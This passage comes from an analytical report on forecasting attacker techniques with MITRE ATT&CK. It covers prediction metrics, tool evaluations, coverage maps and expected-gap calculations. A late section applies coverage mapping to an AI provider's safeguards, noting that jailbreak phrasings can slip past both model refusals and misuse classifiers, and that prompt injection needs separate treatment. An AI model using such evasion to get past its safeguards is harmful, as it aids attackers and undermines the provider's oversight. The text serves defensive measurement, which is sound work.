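The more elaborate methods have the same problem. In weighted matrix factorisation, every cell in E's column is blank, so the only terms that involve E's numbers *v* are *w* Σ (*u*ᵢ·*v*)² and λ|*v*|². Both are smallest when *v* is zero, so E scores 0 whatever the analyst enters. In Bayesian personalised ranking, E appears in training only as the technique that should rank lower. A Markov model with smoothing gives E a small probability, but it gives the same probability to every other technique that has never occurred.

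Designers of recommender systems call this the cold-start problem, and Kuwano and colleagues encountered it when they tested their program on an intrusion at an American defence contractor. The program could not predict five of the intrusion's 26 techniques. ATT&CK listed no group that had used Shared Modules, one of the five, and at most seven groups for each of the others. The program recommends a technique only when the weights of the groups that have used it add up to about 10, so if only one group has used a technique, the intrusion must match that group almost perfectly.

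A predictor can rank techniques that no report mentions by using their written descriptions, which ATT&CK provides for every technique. A language model can turn each description into a list of numbers *t*ⱼ, with similar texts getting similar numbers. The predictor then uses the techniques that do appear in past reports to learn a conversion *M*, so that *v*ⱼ = *M**t*ⱼ. It applies the same conversion to the techniques without a history and ranks them along with the rest.

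This could have helped predict the use of the technique for querying public AI services, which version 19 introduced. Its description probably resembles those of older entries for searching public websites for information about a target. The predictor would then predict it in the same attacks as those entries, before anyone had labelled a report with it.

Similar descriptions do not guarantee similar use. Two ways of stealing passwords from memory may have almost the same description, but an attacker who has succeeded with one has little reason to try the other. A program that recommends the techniques whose descriptions most resemble what the analyst has found will tend to suggest such substitutes. The conversion *M* is safer because it carries over which techniques the older entry appears with, but it still depends on the new entry appearing with the same ones. An analyst also cannot tell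 from a description how many attackers will take up a new technique.

*KillChainGraph* (Singh, Dhanraj and Huang, 2025) relies more heavily on text. It uses a language model trained on security writing to assign ATT&CK techniques to the seven phases of the Cyber Kill Chain, an older model of an attack that runs from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. It then trains classifiers for each phase and links the phases in a graph. The resulting paths can include techniques with no history of use, but the kill chain determines their order, so a path shows which techniques would fit together but not how often attackers have combined them.

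Giving descriptions to a general language model is less promising, at least on older evidence. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4o relevant passages from ATT&CK, its accuracy on the technique questions went from 70% to 69%. They examined 100 questions that the model had answered correctly without the passages and wrongly with them. In 59 of these, the passages were right but the model still contradicted the correct answer.

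All these uses of text only work if a technique already has a written entry. They can help with the 26 techniques that had a description and no reports, but not with forecasting new techniques.

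## How accurate the predictions are

The Technique Inference Engine's first 20 suggestions contain about 40% of the techniques that its developers hid from it. A popularity baseline, which suggests the 20 most frequently reported techniques for every attack, finds 34%. Most of the engine's accuracy therefore comes from some techniques being very common. Both figures measure how well the methods fill gaps in existing reports. There is much less evidence on how well such methods forecast later attacks.

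### Scoring a ranked list

To test a predictor, researchers hide some of the techniques in a report, let the predictor rank all the techniques it has not been given, and check where the hidden ones end up. Recall@K is the share of hidden techniques among the first K suggestions:

recall@K = (hidden techniques among the first K suggestions) / (all hidden techniques)

Suppose a tester hides Ingress Tool Transfer, Proxy and Remote System Discovery, and the predictor's first five suggestions are these:

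| Rank | Suggestion | Hidden technique? | Credit for a hit at this rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Command and Scripting Interpreter | no | 1.00 |
| 2 | Ingress Tool Transfer | yes | 0.63 |
| 3 | Phishing | no | 0.50 |
| 4 | Proxy | yes | 0.43 |
| 5 | Valid Accounts | no | 0.39 |

The list contains two of the three hidden techniques, so recall@5 is 0.67. Recall@3 is 0.33, because only one hidden technique is in the top three.

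Recall@5 would be the same if the two hits were at the top of the list, although an analyst working downwards would reach them sooner. NDCG@K, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain, takes the order into account. A hit at rank *k* earns 1/log₂(*k* + 1), as in the last column, and the total is divided by the highest total that any ranking could earn:

NDCG@K = (credit earned in the first K places) / (credit for a perfect ranking)

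Here the predictor scores 0.63 + 0.43 = 1.06. A perfect ranking would put the three hidden techniques first and score 1.00 + 0.63 + 0.50 = 2.13, so NDCG@5 is 1.06 / 2.13 = 0.50. If the two hits were ranked first and second, NDCG@5 would be 0.77.

### The engine against a fixed list

Turner and colleagues ran each of their two algorithms five times and compared the average scores with the popularity baseline:

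| | Recall@10 | Recall@20 | Recall@50 | NDCG@10 | NDCG@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity baseline | 0.229 | 0.342 | 0.565 | 0.156 | 0.199 |
| Weighted matrix factorisation (the public tool) | 0.261 | 0.404 | 0.626 | 0.170 | 0.223 |
| Bayesian personalised ranking | 0.238 | 0.400 | 0.658 | 0.143 | 0.202 |

The public tool leads on recall@20 by 6 percentage points, or 18% in relative terms. An analyst who is missing one technique would have roughly a 40% chance of finding it among 20 suggestions, instead of 34%. The Bayesian variant finds the most techniques in a list of 50, but it does worse than the baseline on NDCG@10, so an analyst who reads only the first ten suggestions would get a better order from the baseline's fixed list.

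The engine's apparent advantage depends on the comparison. Twenty labels drawn at random from the 637 in that version of ATT&CK would contain about 3% of the hidden techniques, so the engine does about 13 times better than chance. But the fixed list, which a security team can produce by counting, does 11 times better than chance.

The fixed list does so well because many attacks use the same techniques. Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059) appears in a third of the engine's reports and makes up nearly 5% of all the labels, so a fixed list that starts with it should find about one hidden technique in 20 with its first suggestion. *Attackers reveal their arsenal* (Rahman, Basak and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar concentration in 667 reports that ATT&CK cites, where 60 of the 594 techniques account for 66% of all mentions.

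Attackers also have few habits that set them apart. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025) found that 52 groups, or 34%, had at least one technique that ATT&CK links to no other group. Some of these techniques are real peculiarities, such as APT12's calculation of a port or address from the answer to a DNS query. Others probably seem unique only because the records are incomplete. ATT&CK links Network Denial of Service only to APT28, for example, though it is a common form of attack. Combinations of techniques may still distinguish groups that have no unique technique, but a predictor has to learn those combinations from incomplete profiles.

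A six-point gain may still be useful, because the engine is free to use and an analyst searching a large network benefits from any improvement in the order of her searches. But the comparison shows that a recall of 40% is weak evidence that the software has learned how attackers combine techniques.

### What the developers withheld

Turner and colleagues set aside 20% of their data for testing and 10% of the remainder for choosing settings. They define recall in terms of the techniques withheld from each report, which implies that they hid individual techniques and trained on the rest of each report. They do not mention sorting the reports by date.

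The average report has seven labels. The test hides one or two and leaves about five for the software to learn from, but analysts at the start of an investigation may have only two. Turner and colleagues give one example with less information, a breach of MITRE's research network, NERVE. Given four techniques, the engine suggested at least six others that were part of the breach. They do not say how many of those six the fixed list would also have included.

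Hiding labels at random also lets the software train on reports written after the ones it is tested on. Suppose attackers start combining two techniques in 2023, and 50 reports describe the combination over the next year. Random hiding removes one of the two techniques from some of these reports and leaves both visible in most of the others. The software learns the combination from the visible cases and uses it to fill in the hidden ones, but a defender in 2022 would have had none of these reports.

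Several companies often write about the same attack, which adds to the problem. Rahman, Basak and colleagues checked pairs of reports that named the same group or malware. In their samples, 19 of 20 pairs published within a month of each other described the same incident, as did 17 of 20 published one to two months apart, but only 3 of 20 published two to three months apart. They therefore merged reports that were close in time, which accounts for most of the reduction in their collection from 920 reports to 667. Turner and colleagues describe no such step. If their data contain duplicates, a technique hidden from the software in one report may have been available to it in another company's account of the same attack.

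The test is still suitable for its purpose. An analyst investigating a break-in wants to fill gaps in a current case, and most of the relevant patterns are probably already in past reports. A forecast has to work without reports from the period it covers, so testing one requires training a model on earlier reports and scoring it on later ones.

### Tests on later reports

Rahman, Basak and colleagues came close to such a test. They used reports published up to 18 August 2022 to pick 19 "prevalent" techniques, which were either frequent and not in decline or moderately frequent and rising. They also found 425 pairs of techniques that occurred together more often than chance would explain. Then they collected 125 newer reports, published by March 2023, in which security companies had themselves labelled the techniques.

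Eighteen of the 19 prevalent techniques appeared again in the next half-year. Nine were among the 20 most reported techniques in the new set, and four more would have been if the researchers had treated a technique and its sub-techniques as the same.

However, the 19 techniques accounted for a smaller share of mentions in the newer reports, 22% compared with 37% in the older set. The average newer report listed 12.9 techniques, 2.8 of which were among the 19. Attackers may have changed their methods, but the drop could also be due to a change in who labelled the reports. ATT&CK's editors labelled the older reports, and companies labelled the newer ones. The companies sometimes chose the broad technique User Execution, while the list of 19 has its sub-technique Malicious File.

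The result for pairs is harder to interpret. Of the 425 pairs, 228 (54%) appeared in at least one of the 125 newer reports, and 86 of those reports contained at least one pair. However, two unrelated techniques that each occur in 15% of reports would be expected to appear together in about three of the 125 by chance. The researchers did not compare their pairs with pairs of equally common techniques with no earlier association, so the recurrences may only show that common techniques remain common.

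*Attack Forecast and Prediction* also sorts data by time, building partial versions of ATT&CK's network of links in chronological order and checking predictions about future malware against them. It uses a mixture of clustering, link prediction, time series and genetic algorithms. Choosing which date to sort by is difficult, because the first report of a technique's use and its entry in ATT&CK can be far apart. For example, in "paste and run" attacks, a web page tricks a visitor into copying a malicious command and running it. According to a talk summary in MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0* (2025), the first report of their use dates from March 2024, but ATT&CK added an entry for them, Malicious Copy and Paste, only in March 2025. Sorting by entry date would make a technique that had been in use for a year look new.

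### Why KillChainGraph's 99% is not a forecast

KillChainGraph, by Singh and colleagues, reports much higher figures than the Technique Inference Engine. Its best version scores an F1 between 97% and 99% in each of the seven phases of the Cyber Kill Chain. But these scores are for a different task, in which the classifier for each phase identifies a technique from a description of it. This is closer to labelling threat reports than to prediction, because the text already describes the right answer.

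The test is also easy by the standards of labelling tasks. The data are ATT&CK's descriptions, plus variants that the team made by swapping synonyms, reordering words, and translating passages into French, Spanish or German and back. ATT&CK has one main description for each technique, so many of the test texts are presumably rewordings of training texts. For one of the models, the published procedure also uses the test data to decide when to stop training, which tends to inflate the score.

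In KillChainGraph, only the graph linking one phase to the next resembles a forecast. It connects two techniques if the similarity of their descriptions exceeds a threshold, typically between 0.7 and 0.9, where 1 is the maximum. The graph uses no records of actual attacks, even though attackers often follow one technique with a very different one, such as running a PowerShell command after a phishing email. The F1 scores do not measure the accuracy of these links.

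Singh and colleagues demonstrate the whole system on a short account of an invented attack. The attackers search for subdomains, email a malicious Word document to finance staff, install a remote-access program through PowerShell, and copy out financial data. The system's reconstruction correctly includes a malicious attachment and a command interpreter, but it also includes information gathering from Confluence (a program for shared documents), a phishing link, a downgrade attack, and password cracking as the final objective, none of which is in the account. Even a perfect reconstruction would not have been a prediction, because the input already described the whole attack.

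### The case that techniques persist

If attackers use much the same techniques every year, a defender can forecast next year's techniques from this year's. Brian Donohue of Red Canary, a company that monitors its customers' systems for intrusions, spoke at MITRE's ATT&CK conference in October 2025. According to MITRE's summary of the talk, he argued that attackers have relied on the same small set of techniques for years, and that new technologies, changes in what defenders can see and the industry's taste for novelty create an illusion of change.

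Red Canary's data have an advantage over threat reports because they include routine attacks that those reports leave out. In 2025 the company confirmed about 110,000 threats that had got past its customers' other defences. Red Canary's *Methodology* (2026) reports that over five years, 46% of its detections involved at least one of the ten most common techniques and 63% involved at least one of the top 20. According to Matt (2026), in *AI and browser threats stand out in the 2026 Threat Detection Report*, the top ten rarely gains more than two or three new techniques in a year.

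Red Canary gives these percentages for the same five years in which the techniques were most common, so they do not measure how well a list drawn up in advance would have done. More than half of all detections involved none of the top-ten techniques. Matt's conclusion that an organisation can virtually halve its risk by concentrating on these techniques does not follow, because a technique's share of detections is not the same as its share of the damage, and detecting one technique does not always stop an attack.

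The yearly rankings allow a rough check. Red Canary's *2022 Threat Detection Report* (2022) has the top ten for 2021, and Red Canary's *2026 Threat Detection Report* (2026) has the top ten for 2025:

| In both years | Only in 2021 | Only in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| PowerShell and Windows Command Shell | Signed Binary Proxy Execution | Cloud Accounts |
| Windows Management Instrumentation | OS Credential Dumping | Email Forwarding Rule |
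| Ingress Tool Transfer | Process Injection | Email Hiding Rules |
| Obfuscated Files or Information | Scheduled Task/Job | Data from Cloud Storage |
| | Masquerading | Malicious Copy and Paste |
| | Hijack Execution Flow | |

The 2025 list has separate entries for PowerShell and Windows Command Shell, while the 2021 list groups them under Command and Scripting Interpreter. Using the 2021 list as a forecast for 2025 would have got five of the ten entries right. That is a good result for a forecast that takes no work, but five misses are too many to conclude that the list stays the same.

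The largest change is the rise of Cloud Accounts, which is attackers' use of genuine logins to cloud services. It rose from 46th place in 2022 to fourth in 2023, according to *Red Canary detects spike in cloud account compromises and email forwarding rule abuse* (Alsop, 2024). It ranked first in 2024, whereas in every earlier year the top technique had fallen under Command and Scripting Interpreter (Red Canary, 2025). A forecast based on the 2022 ranking would have missed Cloud Accounts, while one based on the 2023 ranking would have placed it near the top.

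Much of that rise may come from changes in what Red Canary monitors and detects. The company labels a threat by the detection rule it triggers, so a technique can enter the ranking only if a rule detects it. In the first half of 2025, Red Canary made about five times as many identity-related detections as in all of 2024. *Ranking the top threats and techniques for the first half of 2025* (Donohue, 2025) attributes the increase to more customers buying identity monitoring and to better detection, and says it does not directly reflect a change in attacks. For the whole of 2025, identity-related threats made up 53% of detections, up from 20%.

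The same problem weakens the evidence that common techniques stay common. Red Canary's list may change little from year to year partly because the company keeps using the same detection rules. If it keeps its PowerShell rules, it will keep finding PowerShell, and it will undercount new techniques until it writes rules for them. The company also tries to stop intrusions early, so techniques from the later stages, such as stealing data or encrypting files, seldom rank highly.

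Other sources give some independent support. The study by Rahman, Basak and colleagues, in which 18 of 19 techniques recurred, used threat reports from many companies. SANS (2025), a security training organisation, compared four annual threat reports and found that all four emphasised the misuse of credentials, though the reviewer works for Red Canary. Agreement among companies in one year makes it less likely that one company's rules produced the finding, but it isn't evidence of stability over time.

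Broad categories also stay near the top more easily than narrow ones. Attackers could replace every script they use, and Command and Scripting Interpreter would still rank near the top. The category is so wide that SANS advises defenders to look at specific procedures within it. Red Canary says something similar about Cloud Accounts, since nearly all malicious activity in the cloud requires a valid account.

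The most common techniques probably change slowly from year to year, so a complex predictor has little room to improve on last year's ranking of them. Research on a related task is consistent with this. *On Collaborative Predictive Blacklisting* (2018) re-examined software that predicts which internet addresses will attack an organisation by combining its history with data from similar victims. The combined methods scored an F1 of at most 0.16, while a simple forecast from each organisation's own recent history scored 0.26. Attackers change addresses far more readily than techniques, so these scores do not carry over to ATT&CK, but only the comparison with a simple forecast revealed the combined methods' weakness.

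### A fair test of a forecast

A fair test needs a cut-off date, such as 1 January 2025. The predictor may learn only from reports published before that date, because a defender could have read nothing else by then, and it should be tested only on attacks that began afterwards. Some reports can't be used for either purpose. For example, CISA published its account of the GeoServer case in September 2025, which is too late for training, but the attackers broke in during July 2024, which is too early for testing. Testers should also merge reports that describe the same attack, so that a much-discussed incident isn't counted several times.

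Both sets of reports need labels from the same version of ATT&CK. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026) converts old labels using MITRE's published links between withdrawn entries and their replacements, and testers can do the same. Predictors that use technique descriptions need the versions from the cut-off date, because a later revision may mention methods that attackers adopted only after that date. *ThreatPilot* (2024) found that MITRE had modified 81.5% of techniques since 2022.

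The predictor should be compared with two simple baselines. One ranks techniques by their frequency in all earlier reports. The other uses only the most recent period, such as the previous year, so it adapts faster when a technique like Cloud Accounts quickly becomes more common. If a predictor beats the first baseline but loses to the second, last year's counts are a better guide to attackers' techniques than the predictor is.

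Testers should report results for common, rare and newly added techniques separately, because an average can hide the only useful difference between two predictors. Suppose a test hides 100 techniques, and the popularity baseline and a more complex predictor find these:

| | Hidden | Found by the baseline | Found by the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common techniques | 80 | 40 | 36 |
| Rare techniques | 15 | 0 | 6 |
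| Newly added techniques | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 40 | 42 |

The predictor and the baseline have similar overall recall (0.40 against 0.42), but the predictor finds 40% of the rare techniques and the baseline finds none. Rare techniques are the ones an analyst would be least likely to check without help. An analyst who already searches routinely for the common techniques should therefore prefer the predictor, even if its overall recall were slightly lower.

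Forecasting newly added techniques needs a separate test, which has to accept predictions in words and let judges who do not know which system wrote them decide whether they match a later entry. The judges should also check when the technique first appeared in public. With a cut-off of 1 January 2025, for example, they should give no credit for predicting Malicious Copy and Paste, because it was already public by then.

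Testing at one cut-off date is not enough, because the following months may be unusual. Small test sets add more uncertainty. With 125 reports, one hidden technique in each and a true recall of 0.40, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, nearly as large as the engine's lead over the fixed list. Testers can reduce this uncertainty by scoring all predictors on the same reports and repeating the test at several cut-off dates.

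Even when the data is split by date, missing labels cause some correct suggestions to be counted as mistakes. Testers could measure how often this happens by asking investigators to check the original logs from a sample of well-documented attacks for evidence of the predictor's highest-ranked suggestions that were marked wrong.

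## Using technique matrices to find gaps in defences

A forecast of attackers' techniques helps a defender little unless she knows which of them she can already detect. Security teams record this on a coverage map, a copy of the ATT&CK matrix in which they colour each technique they have a detection, mitigation or test for. Coverage is the share of techniques that are coloured.

### Making a coverage map

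A small team should start with a single technique, according to Applebaum (2019), in *Getting Started with ATT&CK*, a MITRE guide. His example is Remote Desktop Protocol, a Windows feature for controlling another computer over a network, which attackers use to move between machines. The team lists its existing alerts and checks each one against the technique:

| The alert fires on | Does it detect the technique? |
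|---|---|
| Network traffic over port 22 | No, another protocol uses this port |
| Programs started by Adobe's PDF reader | No |
| Any program named tscon.exe | Yes, ATT&CK's page for the technique recommends it |
| Internal traffic over port 3389 | Yes, this is the protocol's usual port |

The team can mark this technique as detected. If no alert had matched, it would check whether its logs contain the data needed to write one. The team can therefore use three colours, for techniques it detects, techniques it has the data for but no alert, and techniques it lacks the data for. One log source can serve many techniques. In 2019, a record of the commands that start each program was enough to detect 97 of the 244 techniques then in ATT&CK.

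The team then repeats the exercise across the matrix. Larger teams rate their confidence in each detection as low, some or high, and draw a separate map for each security product. They then combine the maps, keeping the highest rating for each technique. They can also add mitigations, such as locking an account after several wrong passwords, which hinders Brute Force. Teams do most of this work in ATT&CK Navigator, MITRE's free program for colouring and annotating the matrix.

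Next, the team compares its map with the techniques of likely attackers. MITRE publishes Navigator files, called layers, for the groups in ATT&CK. MITRE's *G1017 enterprise layer* covers Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that has broken into American critical infrastructure. Each technique the group has used has a score of 1 and a note on how the group used it. Navigator can add the scores from different layers. If the team makes its own layer and gives a score of 2 to every technique it detects, a total of 3 marks a technique that the group uses and the team detects, and a total of 1 marks a technique that the group uses but the team does not detect.

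A group's layer contains only the techniques that analysts have reported, so prediction can help by suggesting others. *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function* (Sundar, 2026) describes defenders using the Technique Inference Engine's suggestions to decide which techniques to search for. If the team cannot detect a suggested technique, it has found a gap that would not appear in the group's layer.

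### Choosing what to build next

The comparison usually reveals more gaps than a team can close. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Top ATT&CK Techniques* includes a calculator that produces a top-ten list for a particular organisation. It scores each technique on three factors, defined in the Center's *Top Attack Technique Methodology*. Prevalence is how often attackers have used the technique, weighted towards recent sightings. A technique's choke-point score is higher if many other techniques lead to it or follow from it, as with Process Injection. Actionability depends on how many public detections and mitigations exist for the technique.

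All three scores have weaknesses. The original prevalence data came from a few companies and ended in July 2021, and the centre could not tell whether a rise reflected more attacks or better detection. It calls its method for finding choke points highly subjective. Actionability lowers the rank of techniques that are hard to detect. For example, Rootkit, the technique of hiding malware deep in the operating system, had no detections or mitigations in the collections the centre searched. The centre argues that a team should spend its time elsewhere, which is reasonable for any one team. But if many organisations follow the same list, they will all have the same gaps, and attackers can use the list to find them.

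In February 2026 Sundar announced a new version, which will take prevalence from public threat reports and let each organisation adapt the scores instead of publishing a fixed list.

Applebaum recommends that the team test each new detection by running an atomic test, a small script that performs one technique, and checking whether the alert fires. He also recommends retesting occasionally, because changes to a network can stop a detection from working without anyone noticing.

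### What commercial products cover

Companies also use coverage to choose security products, and vendors advertise it. Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024), in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, examined the detection rules of three commercial products that look for attacks on individual computers. A rule is a search for a particular pattern in a computer's activity, and its writers label it with one or more techniques. The team collected the rules in October 2022 and compared them with the 191 techniques in version 11 of ATT&CK:

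| | Carbon Black | Splunk | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled rules | 867 | 911 | 473 |
| Techniques with at least one rule | 105 (55%) | 100 (52%) | 92 (48%) |
| Coverage by high-risk rules only | no risk score | 25% | 26% |
| Coverage by high-severity rules only | 46% | no severity score | 26% |

Severity measures the damage an attack could do, and risk combines severity with the likelihood that an alert is genuine. Analysts tend to look at high-scoring alerts first, so a technique with only low-scoring rules may get little attention. Leaving out low-scoring rules halves Splunk's and Elastic's coverage. Carbon Black loses much less, but it provides only a severity score, so the figures do not show how many of its rules are unreliable.

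Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any of the three products. To find out why, three of the researchers read ATT&CK's descriptions. For 21 techniques, they concluded that the suggested detection would work badly, often because it would raise too many false alarms. Another 13 involve systems other than the computers these products monitor, and eight take place on third-party sites. For example, an attacker can research a company's staff on social media without touching its network. The researchers inferred these reasons without explanations from the vendors, but they suggest that full coverage is a poor goal for such a product. A cyber-risk company told the researchers that its customers nonetheless took 90% coverage to mean they were 90% secure.

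### Why a coloured cell can mislead

A single rule is enough to colour a cell, however little of the technique it detects. Elastic had a rule that detects email traffic on port 26, an unusual port that one family of malware uses. Its label is Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol, a technique that covers many ways of sending stolen data out. An attacker who uses another port or protocol will not trigger this rule. In the three products, 10% to 13% of techniques had just one rule. Carbon Black had 142 rules for detecting malicious code run through trusted Windows programs, but on a simple map that cell has the same colour as a cell with one rule.

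Vendors also label the same behaviour differently. Elastic and Splunk had nearly identical rules for suspicious use of nslookup, a program that looks up internet addresses. Elastic labelled its rule Application Layer Protocol, under Command and Control, and Splunk labelled its rule Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol, under Exfiltration. An analyst using Elastic might conclude that the attacker was controlling the computer, while one using Splunk might suspect data theft. A company that used both products would colour two cells in its matrix for rules that detect the same behaviour.

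Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, such as a particular piece of malware, that were named in the rules of at least two products. The products shared 37 of the 296 technique labels for these threats, and for 19 threats they had no label in common. Some of this disagreement may be legitimate, because two rules for the same malware can detect different things it does. The nslookup rules are better evidence of inconsistent labelling because they search for almost the same commands. A MITRE employee told the researchers that such diversity could be good. That may be true when a label only helps an analyst understand an alert, but inconsistent labelling makes counts of covered techniques hard to compare.

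Some techniques look like normal work. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Detection Engineering* calls a technique ambiguous if a defender cannot determine intent from what they can observe. Sundar's examples are compressing files and running ipconfig, which displays a computer's network settings. Common techniques have this problem too. The Center's *Top 15 Techniques* covers the 15 that companies observed most often, and most of them abuse legitimate system tools. A team could set an alert for every use of ipconfig and colour the cell, but its analysts would soon learn to ignore the alert.

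A rule may also search logs for data they don't contain. SANS describes an analyst who searched web proxy logs for file hashes, the digital fingerprints of files. Those logs don't contain hashes, so the search could never have found anything.

### Measuring the quality of coverage

In September 2026 MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense released a method that measures some of what the colours leave out. It divides each technique into implementations, which *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) defines as behaviourally distinct ways of carrying it out. For instance, an attacker can make Windows run a program at a set time by using PowerShell, editing the Registry (the database of Windows settings), or running schtasks.exe. If a technique has eight known implementations and a team's rules detect two, its implementation coverage is 2/8.

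The method also scores each detection on robustness, which is how hard it is to evade, and precision, which is how well it separates attacks from normal activity. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* (2025) has five levels of robustness, from Level 1 for details that an attacker can change easily, such as a file name, to Level 5 for activity that no one can avoid when using the technique. Robustness and precision can conflict. A rule that looks for the file name of a known hacking tool is precise but easy to evade, while a rule that fires whenever anyone creates a scheduled task is hard to evade but also flags normal activity.

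A free calculator reads a team's rules and works out all three measures. Its catalogue of implementations comes from ATT&CK's examples and from Atomic Red Team, Red Canary's library of tests, which a language model broke down into steps. The catalogue omits any method of attack that appears in neither source, so even a score of 8/8 means only that the team detects every catalogued way of carrying out the technique. The calculator's log data come from two Windows sources, so it probably helps little with Cloud Accounts, the top technique in Red Canary's ranking for 2024.

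Implementation coverage also gives every implementation the same weight. If attackers use the two detected methods 80% of the time, a team with 2/8 coverage could catch up to 80% of uses. If they use them 5% of the time, it will miss nearly everything. To estimate the chance of detecting a technique, a team would need to know how often attackers choose each implementation:

*d* = Σ *s*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Here *s*ᵢ is the share of uses that involve implementation *i*, and *d*ᵢ is the chance of detecting that implementation. Threat reports often omit such details, so *s*ᵢ will usually be a guess. Even without these weights, the measure can reveal weaknesses that a heatmap doesn't show. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense applied it to Volt Typhoon's behaviour and found that high technique coverage can hide gaps in implementation coverage.

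### Combining prediction with coverage

Suppose a technique has a probability *p* of appearing in an attack, and the defender has a probability *d* of detecting it when it does. The expected gap for that technique is *p*(1 − *d*), the probability that an attacker uses it undetected. Adding up the gaps for all techniques,

Σ *p*(1 − *d*)

gives the average number of techniques per attack that the defender will miss. In this invented example, the map has three cells:

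| | *p* | *d* | On the map | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique A | 0.6 | 0.9 | coloured | 0.06 |
| Technique B | 0.3 | 0.2 | coloured | 0.24 |
| Technique C | 0.05 | 0 | blank | 0.05 |
| Total | | | | 0.35 |

Raising *d* for B from 0.2 to 0.7 would reduce the total by 0.15, while perfect detection of C, which a team filling in blanks would work on, would reduce it by only 0.05. Work on C should come first only if it costs less than a third as much, or if C does far more damage than B. To account for damage, the team can multiply each gap by the harm the technique causes. If C destroys backups and is ten times as harmful as the others, its weighted gap is 0.5, twice B's.

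The ranking also depends on the estimates of *p*. C would have the largest gap if its true probability were above 0.24. Cyentia found that many techniques never appear in public reports, so those reports cannot always rule out a probability that high.

A team that estimates *p* from its own alerts will undercount the techniques it detects badly. In the example, it would see A in 54% of attacks (0.6 × 0.9), B in 6% and C in none. Using these figures as *p*, it would calculate gaps of 0.054 for A, 0.048 for B and 0 for C. A would look like the top priority, although the team already detects it nine times out of ten. Estimates of *p* should therefore come partly from sources other than the team's alerts, such as investigations that began without an alert or other organisations' incidents.

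During an investigation, the team can update *p* with what it has found. In the earlier example of 1,000 reports, finding one technique raised the probability of another from 2% to 12%. If the team has no alert for the second technique, its gap rises from 0.02 to 0.12, which may justify a manual search. The Technique Inference Engine can't supply these probabilities directly, because its scores only rank techniques. Someone would first have to check how often techniques with a given score are actually present. For long-term planning, when there is no attack to learn from, simple frequencies are probably good enough, because the engine only slightly outperforms a fixed list.

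The total gap is different from the chance of missing an entire attack, since one alert may be enough to expose an intruder. If attackers choose the three techniques independently, the chance of at least one alert is

1 − (1 − 0.54)(1 − 0.06)(1 − 0) ≈ 0.57

Nearly all of this chance comes from A. Improving B's detection to 0.7 would raise the chance to about 0.64. A team that mainly wants to notice intruders should therefore reliably detect a few common techniques, while one that has to reconstruct what the intruders did also needs to reduce the other gaps.

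### A coverage map for an AI provider

An AI provider could build a similar matrix of its safeguards against misuse, but ATT&CK's techniques would work poorly as its cells because the provider sees conversations, not what happens on a victim's systems.

A more useful cell would combine the harmful help a user wants, such as a phishing email, with how the user asks for it. A direct request and each type of jailbreak need separate cells, because a safeguard that stops the direct request may miss the jailbreaks, just as a detection rule may catch only one implementation of a technique. Published jailbreak test suites could supply many of these ways of asking. However, 50 kinds of help and 20 ways of asking make 1,000 cells, and testing each in ten languages makes 10,000, so the provider would have to merge cells that its safeguards handle alike.

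Prompt injection needs its own map because the attacker is not the user. Defences against it are at an earlier stage. In February 2026, Sundar still listed data sources and detections for attacks on AI systems among the centre's plans for the year.

The provider's map could still cover some techniques that a company's map leaves blank. In the study by Virkud and colleagues, the three products together had rules for only four of the ten Reconnaissance techniques and two of the seven Resource Development techniques. Attackers do much of this preparation outside the victim's network, but if they use a chatbot to research a target or write malware, the chatbot's provider can see the requests.

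A misuse classifier is a program that flags conversations in which a user seems to be seeking prohibited help. To estimate *d* for a classifier, the provider needs to know how much misuse it misses. Testers can write 200 attempts for one cell and count how many the classifier flags. This gives a clear figure for each cell, but it measures performance on attempts the testers thought of, which may differ from those of real attackers.

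The alternative is to check real conversations, including some that the classifier did not flag. Suppose reviewers confirm 300 cases of misuse among the flagged conversations, then read a random 10,000 of the million unflagged ones and find one more case. That suggests about 100 missed cases in all, so *d* is 300/400, or 0.75. But because this estimate rests on a single case, the true number of missed cases could plausibly be anywhere from about three to more than 500, which puts *d* between 0.35 and 0.99. Estimates for individual cells would be even less certain. Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as misuse, because a request to analyse malware can look the same whether it comes from a criminal or a defender.

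The provider also has to decide what counts as a success. If the model refuses a request, the user gets no help even if the classifier misses it. If the model refuses 80% of harmful requests and the classifier blocks 80% of the rest, together they stop 96%. But the two figures have to come from the same attempts, because the wording that gets a jailbreak past the model may also get it past the classifier.

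The expected gap does not count false alarms. A classifier that flags every conversation has a *d* of 1 and a gap of 0 but is useless. The map therefore needs a second number in each cell, the share of legitimate requests that the safeguard flags.

False alarms matter most in cybersecurity, where researchers routinely ask for the same things attackers want, such as working exploits for known flaws. Suppose 100 of 100,000 security-related conversations are misuse. A classifier that catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces 90 correct flags and 999 false ones. If the provider makes the classifier more sensitive, so that it catches 95% of the misuse but wrongly flags 3% of the rest, it catches five more cases and raises about 2,000 more false alarms.

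On a company's network, a false alarm usually wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time. If an AI provider blocks automatically, a false alarm may deny an answer or an account to a researcher who is trying to fix a flaw that an attacker would exploit. The provider can reduce this harm by having staff review flags before anything is blocked, or by loosening the limits for researchers whose identity it has verified. But a real attacker may get what he wants during the review, and looser limits give attackers a reason to steal verified accounts.

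## What banned AI accounts show when mapped onto a technique matrix

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, June 2026) uses Anthropic's records of attackers' requests to describe misuse of the company's Claude models in ATT&CK's terms. It labels the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, compares the two halves of that year, scores each account for risk and forecasts which behaviour will matter most next. Enough has happened since to check part of the forecast.

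### How the accounts became data

Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators found the accounts. For each account, the team summarized what the user had done, extracted the techniques from that summary and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics in that version.

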